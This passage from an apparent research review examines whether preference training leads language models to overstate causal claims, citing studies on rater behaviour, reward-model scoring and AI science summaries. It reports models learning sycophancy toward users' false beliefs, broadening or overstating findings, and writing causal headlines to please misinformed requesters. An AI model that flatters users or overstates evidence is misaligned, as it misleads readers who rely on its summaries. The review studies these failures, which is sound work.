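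In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed a similar problem, in which raters' choices train a model to agree with users' false beliefs. They proved that when training pressure is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, the average is not enough to predict whether agreement increases, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low ones.

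They also tested the prediction by having a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each false belief and scoring them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of requests. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several drafts, increasing the number of drafts increased agreement on those requests and reduced it on the others. This supports the claim that a reward gap changes the answers users see, but it does not show that reward models favour causal overstatement.

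### Rewarding overstatement and failing to penalise it

Raters' choices could lead to overstatement in two ways. Raters may notice that "causes" is stronger and prefer it, so training makes the model write it more often. Or they may not notice the difference, so their choices don't train the model to stop overstating. A model that wrote the causal version 30% of the time before training would still do so afterward if the answers didn't differ in any other way.

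In practice, other differences between the answers usually affect raters' choices. Suppose that no rater notices claim strength, but the causal answer is simpler and 60% choose it for that reason. The gap is then 0.41, and with equal starting odds and β = 0.1 the trained model writes the causal answer 98% of the time. It has learned to overstate even though no rater wanted an overstatement. If raters liked detail and the cautious answer had more of it, the same process would make the model more cautious.

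A reward model may also reward the wrong feature. If raters prefer simple answers, and simple answers in the training data usually make causal claims, the model could learn to score causal wording highly even when two answers are equally simple. This is confounding again, with simplicity as the confounder instead of smoking. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain that features that nearly always occur together are hard to separate without a lot of data.

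The same caution applies to real figures like the 55% in the example. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that when only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Raters may have liked the jargon, or the answers with jargon may have been better in other ways.

A few attentive raters could decide whether training favors causal or cautious answers. If 10% of raters notice claim strength and always prefer the causal answer, while the rest choose at random, the causal answer gets 55% of the choices. It gets 45% if the attentive raters always prefer the cautious answer instead. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, it ends up writing "causes" 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

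### What the headline studies predict

Adams and colleagues' three reader categories suggest which differences raters would notice. The last row of the table draws on Gershman and Ullman's experiments with nonsense names. All the predictions are inferences, because none of the participants in these studies compared AI answers.

| Stronger wording | Weaker wording | Would raters notice? | Likely effect of training |
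|---|---|---|---|
| "causes" | "is associated with" | Usually | Raters can reward or penalise the stronger claim |
| "can cause" | "is associated with" | Usually | The same, but probably weaker |
| "might increase" | "is associated with" | Seldom | Other features decide |
| "increases the risk" | "is associated with an increased risk" | Often, but both sound causal | Little penalty for the stronger claim |

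The headline studies did not measure preference, so they can't be used to predict whether raters would reward the stronger claim in the first two rows. In the experiment by Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues, psychologists gave lower quality ratings for "causes", which suggests that a noticeable difference can also count against the stronger claim.

The prediction is clearer for the third row. If raters treat "might increase" and "is associated with" alike, the difference in claim strength should have almost no effect on reward, and raters will choose whichever answer is shorter, plainer or more detailed. Whether "might increase" counts as an overstatement depends on the standard used to judge it.

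Raters may miss larger differences in wording in long answers, which often describe findings before drawing a conclusion. The summaries in the experiment by Stovitz and colleagues also described findings first, and many readers saw little difference even between "increased with" and "affects". However, raters can compare two wordings, which those readers could not do.

Even raters who notice the stronger wording may not penalise it, because if they have not seen the study, they may judge the claim by its plausibility. Someone who already believes that coffee is harmful may choose the answer that uses "causes" as the more accurate one.

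## Whether raters and reward models favour overstated claims

No published experiment seems to have had raters or reward models choose between two answers that differ only in how strongly they claim a cause. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of how people judge confident and doubtful answers, and from newer work on caveats, citations and a common way of limiting a claim. None of these studies measured the strength of causal claims.

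### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

A rater who doesn't know whether coffee is harmful may judge an answer by how sure it sounds. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone makes raters overlook mistakes. They gave five language models requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and instructed them to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers, who could not see this instruction, marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

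| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers / researchers | Changed information from the request: crowdworkers / researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most there. The crowdworkers marked more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

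The last column is more relevant to causal claims. If a user pastes in an abstract and the model's summary replaces "is associated with" with "causes", it has changed information from the request. The rater has the abstract on the screen and doesn't need to look anything up, yet crowdworkers missed most errors of this kind too.

Hosking and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to accept a statement as true when a writer presents it confidently as fact. They told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but this takes effort, and it is tempting to judge by a general impression of the answer instead. The crowdworkers also marked answers as less factual when they belonged to a different request, which supports this explanation because being off topic does not make a statement false.

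The hidden instruction also changed the length and content of the answers, however. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin instead. The error rates that the researchers themselves found are also imprecise because, judging by the percentages in the table, each row covers only 48 to 59 answers. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference in factual errors between assertive and cautious answers runs from −3 to 27 points. But the gap between crowdworkers and researchers on the assertive answers is much too large to be due to the small samples.

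Raters who miss an error don't necessarily prefer the answer that contains it. Hosking and colleagues had separate groups of crowdworkers rate how assertive answers were and how good they were overall, and the two ratings were strongly correlated (r = 0.68). They note that assertiveness may make an answer seem better, but people may also find an answer more assertive because it is good. Their evidence about the effect of training is preliminary. Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than another model, Command, when raters considered their answers equally good, but the two models also differed in other ways.

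### Raters dislike doubt more than they like certainty

Critics of preference training often claim that raters reward confidence. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters favour confident answers over admissions of doubt, and that models therefore learn to speak as if they know things they don't. DeVilling collected no data on raters' choices, and the best-known data support only part of the claim.

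Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, distinguished three ways to answer a question such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?":

- a plain statement ("It's Nouakchott")
- a strengthened one ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott")
- a doubtful one ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott")

Researchers tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities, using 30 phrases that language models often produce. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, those strengthened with expressions of certainty scored 0.82, and those expressing doubt scored −1.86. The reward model penalised doubt, but it also scored "I'm certain" well below a plain answer.

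Zhou and colleagues then examined the datasets used to train the reward model. Raters chose texts that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. This means they chose the plain text in between 52% and 55% of these comparisons, depending on how "9% more often" is interpreted.

The reward model's preference was much stronger than that. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.21 between the scores of plain and strengthened statements corresponds to a 96% chance of choosing the plain one. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight human preference, or its scores may have been unreliable for such short responses, which were probably unlike most of its training data.

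In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI system's answers to hard questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements strengthened with phrases like "I'm certain", but relied on statements that expressed doubt only about 10% of the time. This helps explain why extra certainty gains so little, since a plain statement already sounds confident.

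These raters are therefore better described as disliking doubt than as liking confidence. A dislike of doubt gives them no direct reason to choose between "coffee causes the illness" and "coffee is associated with the illness", because neither statement expresses doubt.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. The versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before the training used more phrases expressing doubt than certainty, and the versions from after it used more expressing certainty. These models, like those that Hosking and colleagues tested, date from 2023 or before, so the results are out of date as evidence of how language models write, though people's reactions to doubtful wording have probably changed less.

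### How causal strength differs from confidence

Confidence is how sure a writer sounds about a claim. Causal strength also depends on which claim the writer is making.

| | Doubtful | Plain | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Coffee may be associated with the illness | Coffee is associated with the illness | Coffee is definitely associated with the illness |
| Cause | Coffee may cause the illness | Coffee causes the illness | Coffee definitely causes the illness |

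In the invented coffee survey, a writer could report the association with complete confidence, but the plain causal claim is false. Zhou and colleagues compared answers that make the same claim with more or less doubt, like the sentences within a row. A writer who changes "is associated with" to "causes" moves to a different row and makes a claim that needs different evidence.

Raters or reward models that dislike doubt would tend to prefer both "causes" and "is associated with" to the hedged causal claim "may cause". Training could therefore push a model from "may cause" towards either an overstatement or a plain report of the correlation, depending on which alternative appeared in its other answers.

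Raters might also, plausibly, read "is associated with" as a doubtful way of saying "causes", since participants in the headline experiments by Adams and colleagues treated the phrase much like "might". Raters who dislike doubt would then mark down the accurate wording too. But the psychologists who marked down "causes" in the experiment by Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues seem to have reacted to what the sentence claimed rather than how sure it sounded.

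The result from Hosking and colleagues applies more easily to causal claims, because their raters missed most errors in assertive answers, and an unsupported "causes" is an error. If raters also miss this kind of error, that would explain why training fails to remove overstatement, but not why it would add any.

### Caveats and citations in newer analyses

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives a more mixed picture of how people react to caution. It uses a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 AI answers from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each request, so the researchers could compare the ratings one person gave to different answers to the same question. They adjusted for which model wrote the answer and for a dozen features of its text.

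Length had the largest effect, with an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scoring 5.56 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered the score by 2.14 points per standard deviation, while cautious phrases and caveats changed it by only 0.05 points. The standard error of 0.16 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.4, so such phrases had little or no effect on scores in this dataset.

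This need not contradict the dislike of doubt that Zhou and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues counted caution phrases to measure how safe an answer was, so their count probably includes warnings about risks as well as doubts about evidence. They also held length constant, but a real caveat makes an answer longer, and people rewarded length, so adding one might even raise the score. But many of the conversations were about personal values or controversial topics, and people may react differently to a caveat about a medical study.

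Participants had also rated beforehand what they wanted from an AI system, giving "factual and informative" answers an average importance of 89 out of 100. But people who rated an attribute as more important did not clearly put more weight on the text feature meant to represent it. The average difference was 0.09 points (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

The feature meant to represent factual content counted numbers and capitalised words. It barely tracked people's judgements of how factual an answer was, and length tracked them better, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to accuracy. Even so, it is a reason not to rely on surveys. A rater may sincerely want accurate claims and still choose "causes", perhaps because the answer that contains it is longer and seems more informative.

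Expert raters who can check the sources are more promising. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 choices by 102 researchers between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. Both answers cited papers that the raters could open. An answer's chance of winning was 1.8 percentage points higher when its sources were one standard deviation more varied. The chance was 3.5 points lower when the answer had more citations overall, so the raters weren't simply impressed by a large number of references.

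In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, raters with doctoral-level training tended to reject answers whose citations did not match the reference list. AI judges comparing the same answers showed no such tendency. When Hou and colleagues shuffled the titles in an answer's reference list or falsified the publication years, however, the judges became 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to choose that answer. But plausible wrong years had a larger effect than impossible future years, so the judges may not have been assessing whether the references were valid.

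An answer can overstate a causal claim even if its references are correct. For example, it could say that coffee causes an illness and cite a real survey that found only an association. To catch this, a rater would have to open the survey and check whether its design supports the word "causes". Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may use shortcuts when they judge citations.

Some paired answers in this dataset differ in claim strength. Hou and colleagues print one pair about how a language model's size affects its performance in several languages. One answer calls the matter "a subject of ongoing study", while the other begins by stating that larger models "generally enhance" performance. Researchers could code thousands of such pairs for causal strength and see which answers won.

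### Why existing choices cannot settle the question

It would be useful to count how often raters prefer the answer that uses "causes" when only one of a pair does, but the result would be another correlation. Suppose one model writes better answers than another, and raters prefer its answers 70% of the time, whichever verbs they use. If the better model uses "causes" in 60% of its answers and the weaker one in 20%, the answer with "causes" will win 64% of those pairs, even though no rater cares about claim strength. If the two models' rates are swapped, it will win only 36%.

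Analysts can remove this confounder by adjusting for the model, as Chen and colleagues and Hou and colleagues did, but they cannot adjust for everything that makes one answer better than another, such as how well established the finding is. Both teams therefore present their results as associations.

*Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* compared correlational and experimental estimates of how 50 features of language in news headlines affect clicks. The two disagreed about whether a feature raised or lowered clicks 20% to 50% of the time. At the upper end, the correlations did no better than chance. They understated the effects in one dataset and overstated them in the other, so analysts could not have corrected for a bias in a known direction. Standard adjustments, including one for differences between platforms, did not solve the problem.

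The error rate may be lower for preference data, where both answers respond to the same request. But the preferences are small, like the one for plain texts over strengthened ones, and a modest difference in quality between the texts could produce or reverse them.

### Pairs that differ in one phrase

Researchers can avoid much of this confounding by writing the pairs themselves. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did so in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* to investigate whether preference training might be responsible for the rise of "rather than", which had become about seven times as common in language technology papers as in 2019.

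The first analysis used existing datasets. After adjustment for length, answers that contained "rather than" had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning in the two datasets with human raters. In the two datasets with AI judges, the odds were 9% higher in one and about equal in the other. As with causal claims, answers with the phrase may have won more often because they were better.

The researchers then took 424 sentences from research papers and made two new versions of each. One left out the "rather than" clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. Four public reward models scored all three versions.

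Zamaraeva and colleagues found that all four reward models preferred the original sentences, which contained a "rather than" clause, to shortened versions without it. Adding a neutral clause to the shortened versions produced 54% to 70% of the same gain, so most of the apparent preference for "rather than" was a preference for more text in that position. The original still beat the neutral version in 67% to 71% of cases. However, the study could not fully separate the effect of the phrase from that of the clause's content, and all four models came from one family.

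The same method would work for causal claims. Researchers could take sentences from real answers, change only the linking words, and compare the scores for "is associated with" and "causes". They would also need to test rewordings that don't change the strength of the claim, such as replacing "is associated with" with "is correlated with". If this changed scores as much as replacing it with "causes", the results would not be evidence of a preference for causal claims.

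Some uses of "rather than" express scientific caution. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe "disavowals", in which writers decline a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". A disavowal such as "this is an association rather than an effect" limits the causal claim without sounding unsure, so it might avoid the penalty for doubt and even score higher because reward models favour the phrase. This is speculative, because only about a tenth of the uses in a sample from 2026 papers were disavowals, and the category also includes writers who reject a description of their work as too modest.

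Recent models do write disavowals, especially after criticism. Zamaraeva and colleagues had language models draft papers and revise them in response to a critical review. After revision, the share of "rather than" phrases that were disavowals rose from 11% to 23% in papers by Anthropic's Claude models and from 6% to 26% in those by OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Human readers may not welcome this caution, however. The two researchers who labelled the phrases found disavowals annoying more often than other uses, though for one of them the difference was clear in only one of two samples.

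### A decisive test

Researchers could test people's preferences directly by showing them a request and two answers matched in length, simplicity, detail and expressed confidence. For example, one answer could be "Coffee drinkers fall ill more often" and the other "Coffee makes people ill". The pairs should cover many findings, because a result from the coffee pair alone might reflect only what people think about coffee. The order of the answers should be random.

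Some raters would see an abstract of the study and others would not. The abstract should come in two versions, identical except that one describes an observational study and the other a randomised trial. The trial version is essential because it would make "makes people ill" the better answer, and preferring the causal answer is a problem only when the evidence doesn't support it. The table gives the share of raters who would choose the causal answer under different explanations of their behaviour.

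| How raters choose | Observational study shown | Randomised trial shown | Study hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore claim strength | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| They like causal claims | Above 50% | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| They follow the evidence | Below 50% | Above 50% | No clear prediction |
| They go by plausibility | Depends on the topic | Depends on the topic | Depends on the topic |

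The test should include both lay people and experts, since the psychologists who marked down "causes" may not be typical of raters. It should ask participants for their choice before mentioning causation. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just checked answers for specific errors gave those errors more weight in their overall scores, so asking about causation first could create the vigilance the test is supposed to measure.

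Suppose that raters really choose the causal answer 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 780 comparisons:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

That number covers one column of the table and one kind of rater, so three columns and two kinds of rater would take about 4,700 comparisons. Detecting a difference between two groups takes more comparisons than detecting a preference within one. If raters chose the causal answer 55% of the time with the study hidden and 50% of the time with it shown, the researchers would need about 1,560 comparisons in each group to detect the difference.

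These figures also assume that every comparison is independent. If each rater judged 20 pairs, and any two choices by the same rater had a correlation of only 0.05, the required number of comparisons would rise from 780 to about 1,500. Choices about the same finding would also be correlated, which is another reason to use many findings.

A study of this size could still miss a preference large enough to matter in training. By the formula in the previous section, if 52% of raters chose the causal answer, a model that started out equally likely to write either answer would write the causal one 69% of the time after training with β = 0.1. Detecting a 52% preference would take about 4,900 comparisons. Reward models could score thousands of pairs cheaply, but their scores may not match people's preferences, as the scores for plain and strengthened statements suggest.

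Even if raters clearly prefer a certain wording, preference training might not make a model use it more. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, from before and after preference training. "Rather than" was no more common in the final version, although raters and reward models elsewhere favoured it. The comparison was small, and the model rarely used the phrase at any stage. A decisive test would therefore end by training two copies of the same model on the same comparisons, but leaving out the pairs that differ in causal strength for one copy. Both copies would then summarise the same observational studies, and coders who did not know which copy wrote each summary would count the causal claims.

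## How readers judge science summaries written by AI

People already ask chatbots to summarise research, so an overstated summary can mislead them whether or not preference training contributed to the overstatement. The effect depends on how strong the summary's claims are and how readers interpret them. Researchers have mostly studied these two factors separately, and most have measured how broad or credible a claim was rather than whether it was causal.

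### Conclusions broader than the paper's

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. Ten models wrote the summaries, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

The researchers classed a text as having a broad conclusion if it stated at least one result in any of these ways:

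- as a generic, which is a general statement in the present tense without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- in the present tense instead of the past tense
- as a recommendation

The researchers counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it had a broad conclusion and the original text had none. They did not judge whether the broader conclusion was justified.

The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, only 20 did.

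| Model | Simple request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Only the 80 abstracts without a broad conclusion could be overgeneralised. With the simple request, Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of these, ChatGPT-4o 48 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Llama's summaries were 39 times as likely as the abstracts to have a broad conclusion, but this figure is an odds ratio. Broad conclusions appeared in 89% of Llama's summaries and 20% of the abstracts, so they were about four and a half times as common in the summaries.

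None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science. The difference between model families is less clear than their recommendation suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 had almost the same count, yet they describe only ChatGPT-4.5's summaries as significantly broader than the abstracts. The p-value for ChatGPT-4.5 was 0.047, above the stricter threshold of 0.025 they had set for this analysis.

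Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies seemed to backfire, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by an amount that could be due to chance. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make models more likely to produce it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They did not test this explanation. They also tried only one such instruction, so other requests for accuracy may work better.

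The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. University press officers, who often strengthen claims, might have done worse than these experts.

The Utrecht University press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* overstates the study's results. It reports that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study counted broader conclusions, which are not always inaccurate. The 73% comes from one model, Llama 3.3, when it was instructed to avoid inaccuracies.

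### A broad claim is not always a causal one

A summary can make a finding broader without making it causal, and the reverse is also possible.

| | Past tense | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Coffee was associated with the illness | Coffee is associated with the illness |
| Cause | Coffee increased the risk of the illness | Coffee increases the risk of the illness |

Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes from the left column to the right, but a causal overstatement is a change from the top row to the bottom. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) makes the same distinction, treating causality, certainty, generalisation and sensationalism as separate dimensions along which a report can differ from a study.

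In one of the 4,900 summaries, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers, where the abstract had "was associated with". This made the claim broader but no more causal. Another abstract stated that, among women who had had gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". This is a plain causal claim, but the researchers listed it as an example of a change from past to present tense. Their method would have missed the change if ChatGPT-4o had written "lowered".

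A recommendation usually implies that one thing causes another. When given the simple request, the four older models turned a description into a recommendation in only 1.5% to 3% of their summaries.

The study therefore does not report a rate of causal overstatement. The full articles Peters and Chin-Yee chose were clinical studies that provide key evidence on whether treatments work, and a causal conclusion may be correct when it comes from a randomised trial.

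A summary can also match its source and still overstate the evidence. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, so a chatbot that can read only the abstract would start from the stronger version. However, the ratings rely on the model's judgment, and they measure the strength of claims in general, not causal strength.

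### Headlines about spurious correlations

In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) collected 100 abstracts about correlations with no plausible causal explanation and asked three models to write a news headline for each. Causal claims appeared in 35% of GPT-4o-Mini's headlines and 34% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), the team then repeated the test with 1,000 abstracts and also asked the models to write as a senior researcher presenting the findings on a university website.

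| Model | Causal headlines, writing as a journalist | Causal headlines, writing as a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

These figures include hedged claims, such as a headline that Taylor Swift's popularity "may be driving up" fossil fuel use in the British Virgin Islands. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, readers judged headlines with "may" to be about as causal as those with "associated with". The figures would therefore be lower if claims were grouped the way readers group them, though the published totals do not show by how much.

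The absurd topics make the rates hard to apply to health news. If models, like people, are less likely to claim an implausible cause, the rates would be higher for a topic like coffee and heart disease. But absurd topics also encourage joke headlines. One causal headline was "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", which few readers would believe. The rates are close to the 22% that an earlier study found for exaggeration in press releases written by people, but the comparison means little because the topics were so absurd.

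Causal wording in the abstract seemed to influence Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it wrote as a journalist, 72% of its headlines were correlational if the abstract contained causal wording, and 84% if it did not. The share was only slightly higher, at 86%, when the abstract explicitly stated that correlation does not imply causation, and GPT-4o-Mini was no more cautious with such abstracts. Carro and colleagues sorted the abstracts by wording instead of rewriting them, so other differences between the abstracts could explain these results.

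In the smaller study, the researchers also worded the request as if it came from a journalist who wrongly thought the abstract showed a cause. All three models then wrote causal headlines more often. GPT-4o-Mini had the largest increase, which Carro and colleagues report as 17%. Even with the misleading request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote causal headlines less often than the other two models did without it.

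This result suggests that a chatbot may make its strongest causal claims to people who already believe them. Raters who like agreement could encourage this, but a model that writes a causal headline for such a journalist may only be following what it takes to be an instruction.

Newer models have replaced these three as well, so the rates do not describe today's chatbots. Carro and colleagues have published their abstracts, so others could easily repeat the test with current models.

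### How people and models rate general statements

If AI summaries contain more generics, it matters how readers interpret them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested this with 18 research findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding had three versions:

- a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events")
- the same claim in the past tense
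- a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests"

The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology and medicine. All but 13 of the laypeople had a bachelor's degree. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The participants and models rated, on five-point scales, how widely a finding applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to do something with it, such as share it (its "impact").

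Across all groups, readers rated past-tense findings 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged findings 0.30 points lower. But they rated past-tense findings slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points) and hedged findings less credible (by 0.14). Restricting a claim to what happened in a study therefore doesn't seem to reduce its credibility, while expressing doubt may reduce it a little.

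The next table shows how ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Scientists who write "statins reduce the risk" may expect readers to interpret the claim more narrowly than laypeople do. The models gave higher ratings than laypeople on all three scales, with the largest difference for credibility.

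Higher ratings aren't necessarily mistakes, since many of the findings have support from other research, and DeepSeek's explanations of its ratings often included such support. Unlike answers from 50 different people, the 50 sets of ratings all come from one model, so a small margin of error shows that this model responds consistently, not how other models would respond.

Peters and colleagues suggest that models may write so many generics because they overrate how credible generics are, but their own results fit this only partly. Asked how best to report an invented finding about a treatment, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time. DeepSeek usually chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", even though it too had rated generics as much more credible than laypeople did.

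The experiment did not measure causal interpretation. The statins finding keeps its causal verb in all three versions, so the differences in ratings come from tense and hedging. Participants also read single sentences the researchers had adapted from journal articles, not summaries written by a model.

### Simpler summaries and trust in scientists

In *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) gave people summaries written by GPT-4. The journal *PNAS* asks scientists to write a short summary of each paper for non-specialists. Markowitz had GPT-4 write its own version from the abstract, using similar instructions, and found that GPT-4's summaries used more everyday words than the scientists' did.

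In one experiment, 274 people each read three summaries, some by scientists and some by GPT-4, and rated the scientist who had supposedly written each one. A second experiment with 250 people used 20 pairs of summaries, up from five in the first.

| Average rating of the scientist (1 to 7) | First experiment: GPT-4 / scientists | Second experiment: GPT-4 / scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 4.72 / 4.47 | 4.81 / 4.73 |
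| Trustworthy | 4.70 / 4.42 | 4.71 / 4.64 |
| Intelligent | 5.00 / 5.15 | 5.07 / 5.24 |

The GPT-4 summaries made scientists seem more credible and trustworthy in the first experiment, but these differences were smaller and not statistically significant in the second. In both experiments, the summaries made scientists seem slightly less intelligent. Markowitz chose the pairs that differed most in how common their words were, so a typical pair would probably show smaller effects.

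Participants in the second experiment also understood the GPT-4 summaries better. They wrote more accurate accounts of the content, although their advantage on a multiple-choice question was not significant. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, scored the accounts without being told which version each person had read. People tend to reuse words from what they have just read, so the higher scores might be partly due to the models favoring GPT-4's phrasing.

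Readers who understand a summary better also don't necessarily understand the research better. Another language model wrote the multiple-choice questions from the two summaries, without the full paper. If a paper reports an association and the AI summary turns it into a cause, a reader who repeats the causal claim has understood the summary but has been misled about the study. Markowitz did not check whether either summary overstated causes, though he warns that simpler summaries may lose nuance.

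### The text and the label

Participants in Markowitz's experiments did not know that a model had written some of the summaries, and they thought the GPT-4 versions were more likely to be human-written than the scientists' own. His results therefore show the effect of the text. They don't measure the effect of a label, which is how readers' judgments of the same text change when they are told, truthfully or not, that a model wrote it.

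To separate the two effects, researchers need to vary both. In this invented example, the numbers are average credibility ratings.

| | Labelled as written by a scientist | Labelled as written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text by a scientist | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Text by AI | 4.7 | 4.4 |

Readers rate the AI text 0.2 points more credible than the scientist's under either label, and they rate either text 0.3 points less credible when it is labelled as AI-written. Researchers who compared only correctly labelled summaries would find ratings of 4.5 for the scientist and 4.4 for the AI. They might conclude that AI writes slightly less credible summaries, although the label alone causes the lower rating.

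Asking readers to guess who wrote a text does not measure the effect of a label either. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026), 99 Polish students each read one of three GPT-4 dialogues about exercise and mental health. About 62% realised that an AI was involved, but the researchers asked about this only after the students had rated the text. Students who guessed correctly may also have differed from the others in what they knew about AI.

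GPT-4 wrote all three dialogues, so the experiment shows how students responded to their content. The students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility. The one with unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", scored 3.73, and the one with entirely fictional mechanisms scored 3.36. The students could evidently recognise crude errors in fluent AI text. A change from "is associated with" to "causes" would be harder to notice, because the claim can remain plausible.

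Isch and colleagues labelled their feedback on research abstracts as coming from AI but did not test the same feedback with a human label, so they cannot say whether the AI label made it more or less persuasive.

None of these experiments measured what causal conclusions people drew from AI-written summaries. Isch and colleagues came closest by counting how often readers summarized findings in causal terms, but those readers saw researchers' abstracts, some of them reworded. The same method would work with AI summaries of observational studies.

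Researchers could also borrow a design from *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), which used pairs of medical abstracts with and without "spin" (wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify). Language models then wrote plain-language versions of both. If readers drew different causal conclusions from the two plain-language versions, the spin must have survived the rewriting.

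### Whether preference training explains the broad claims

Peters and Chin-Yee propose that preference training may have taught models to generalise too broadly. In the Utrecht press release, Peters says the people involved "may prefer LLM responses that sound helpful and widely applicable". This is conjecture, since the study collected no data on raters' choices.

Chin-Yee also offers another explanation, that models pick up the habit from their training texts, because scientists often generalise too broadly themselves. Peters points out that many of the original papers contained no such generalisations, yet their summaries did. But a model could have learned from millions of other texts to describe science in the present tense, as people usually do, regardless of how the abstract is worded.

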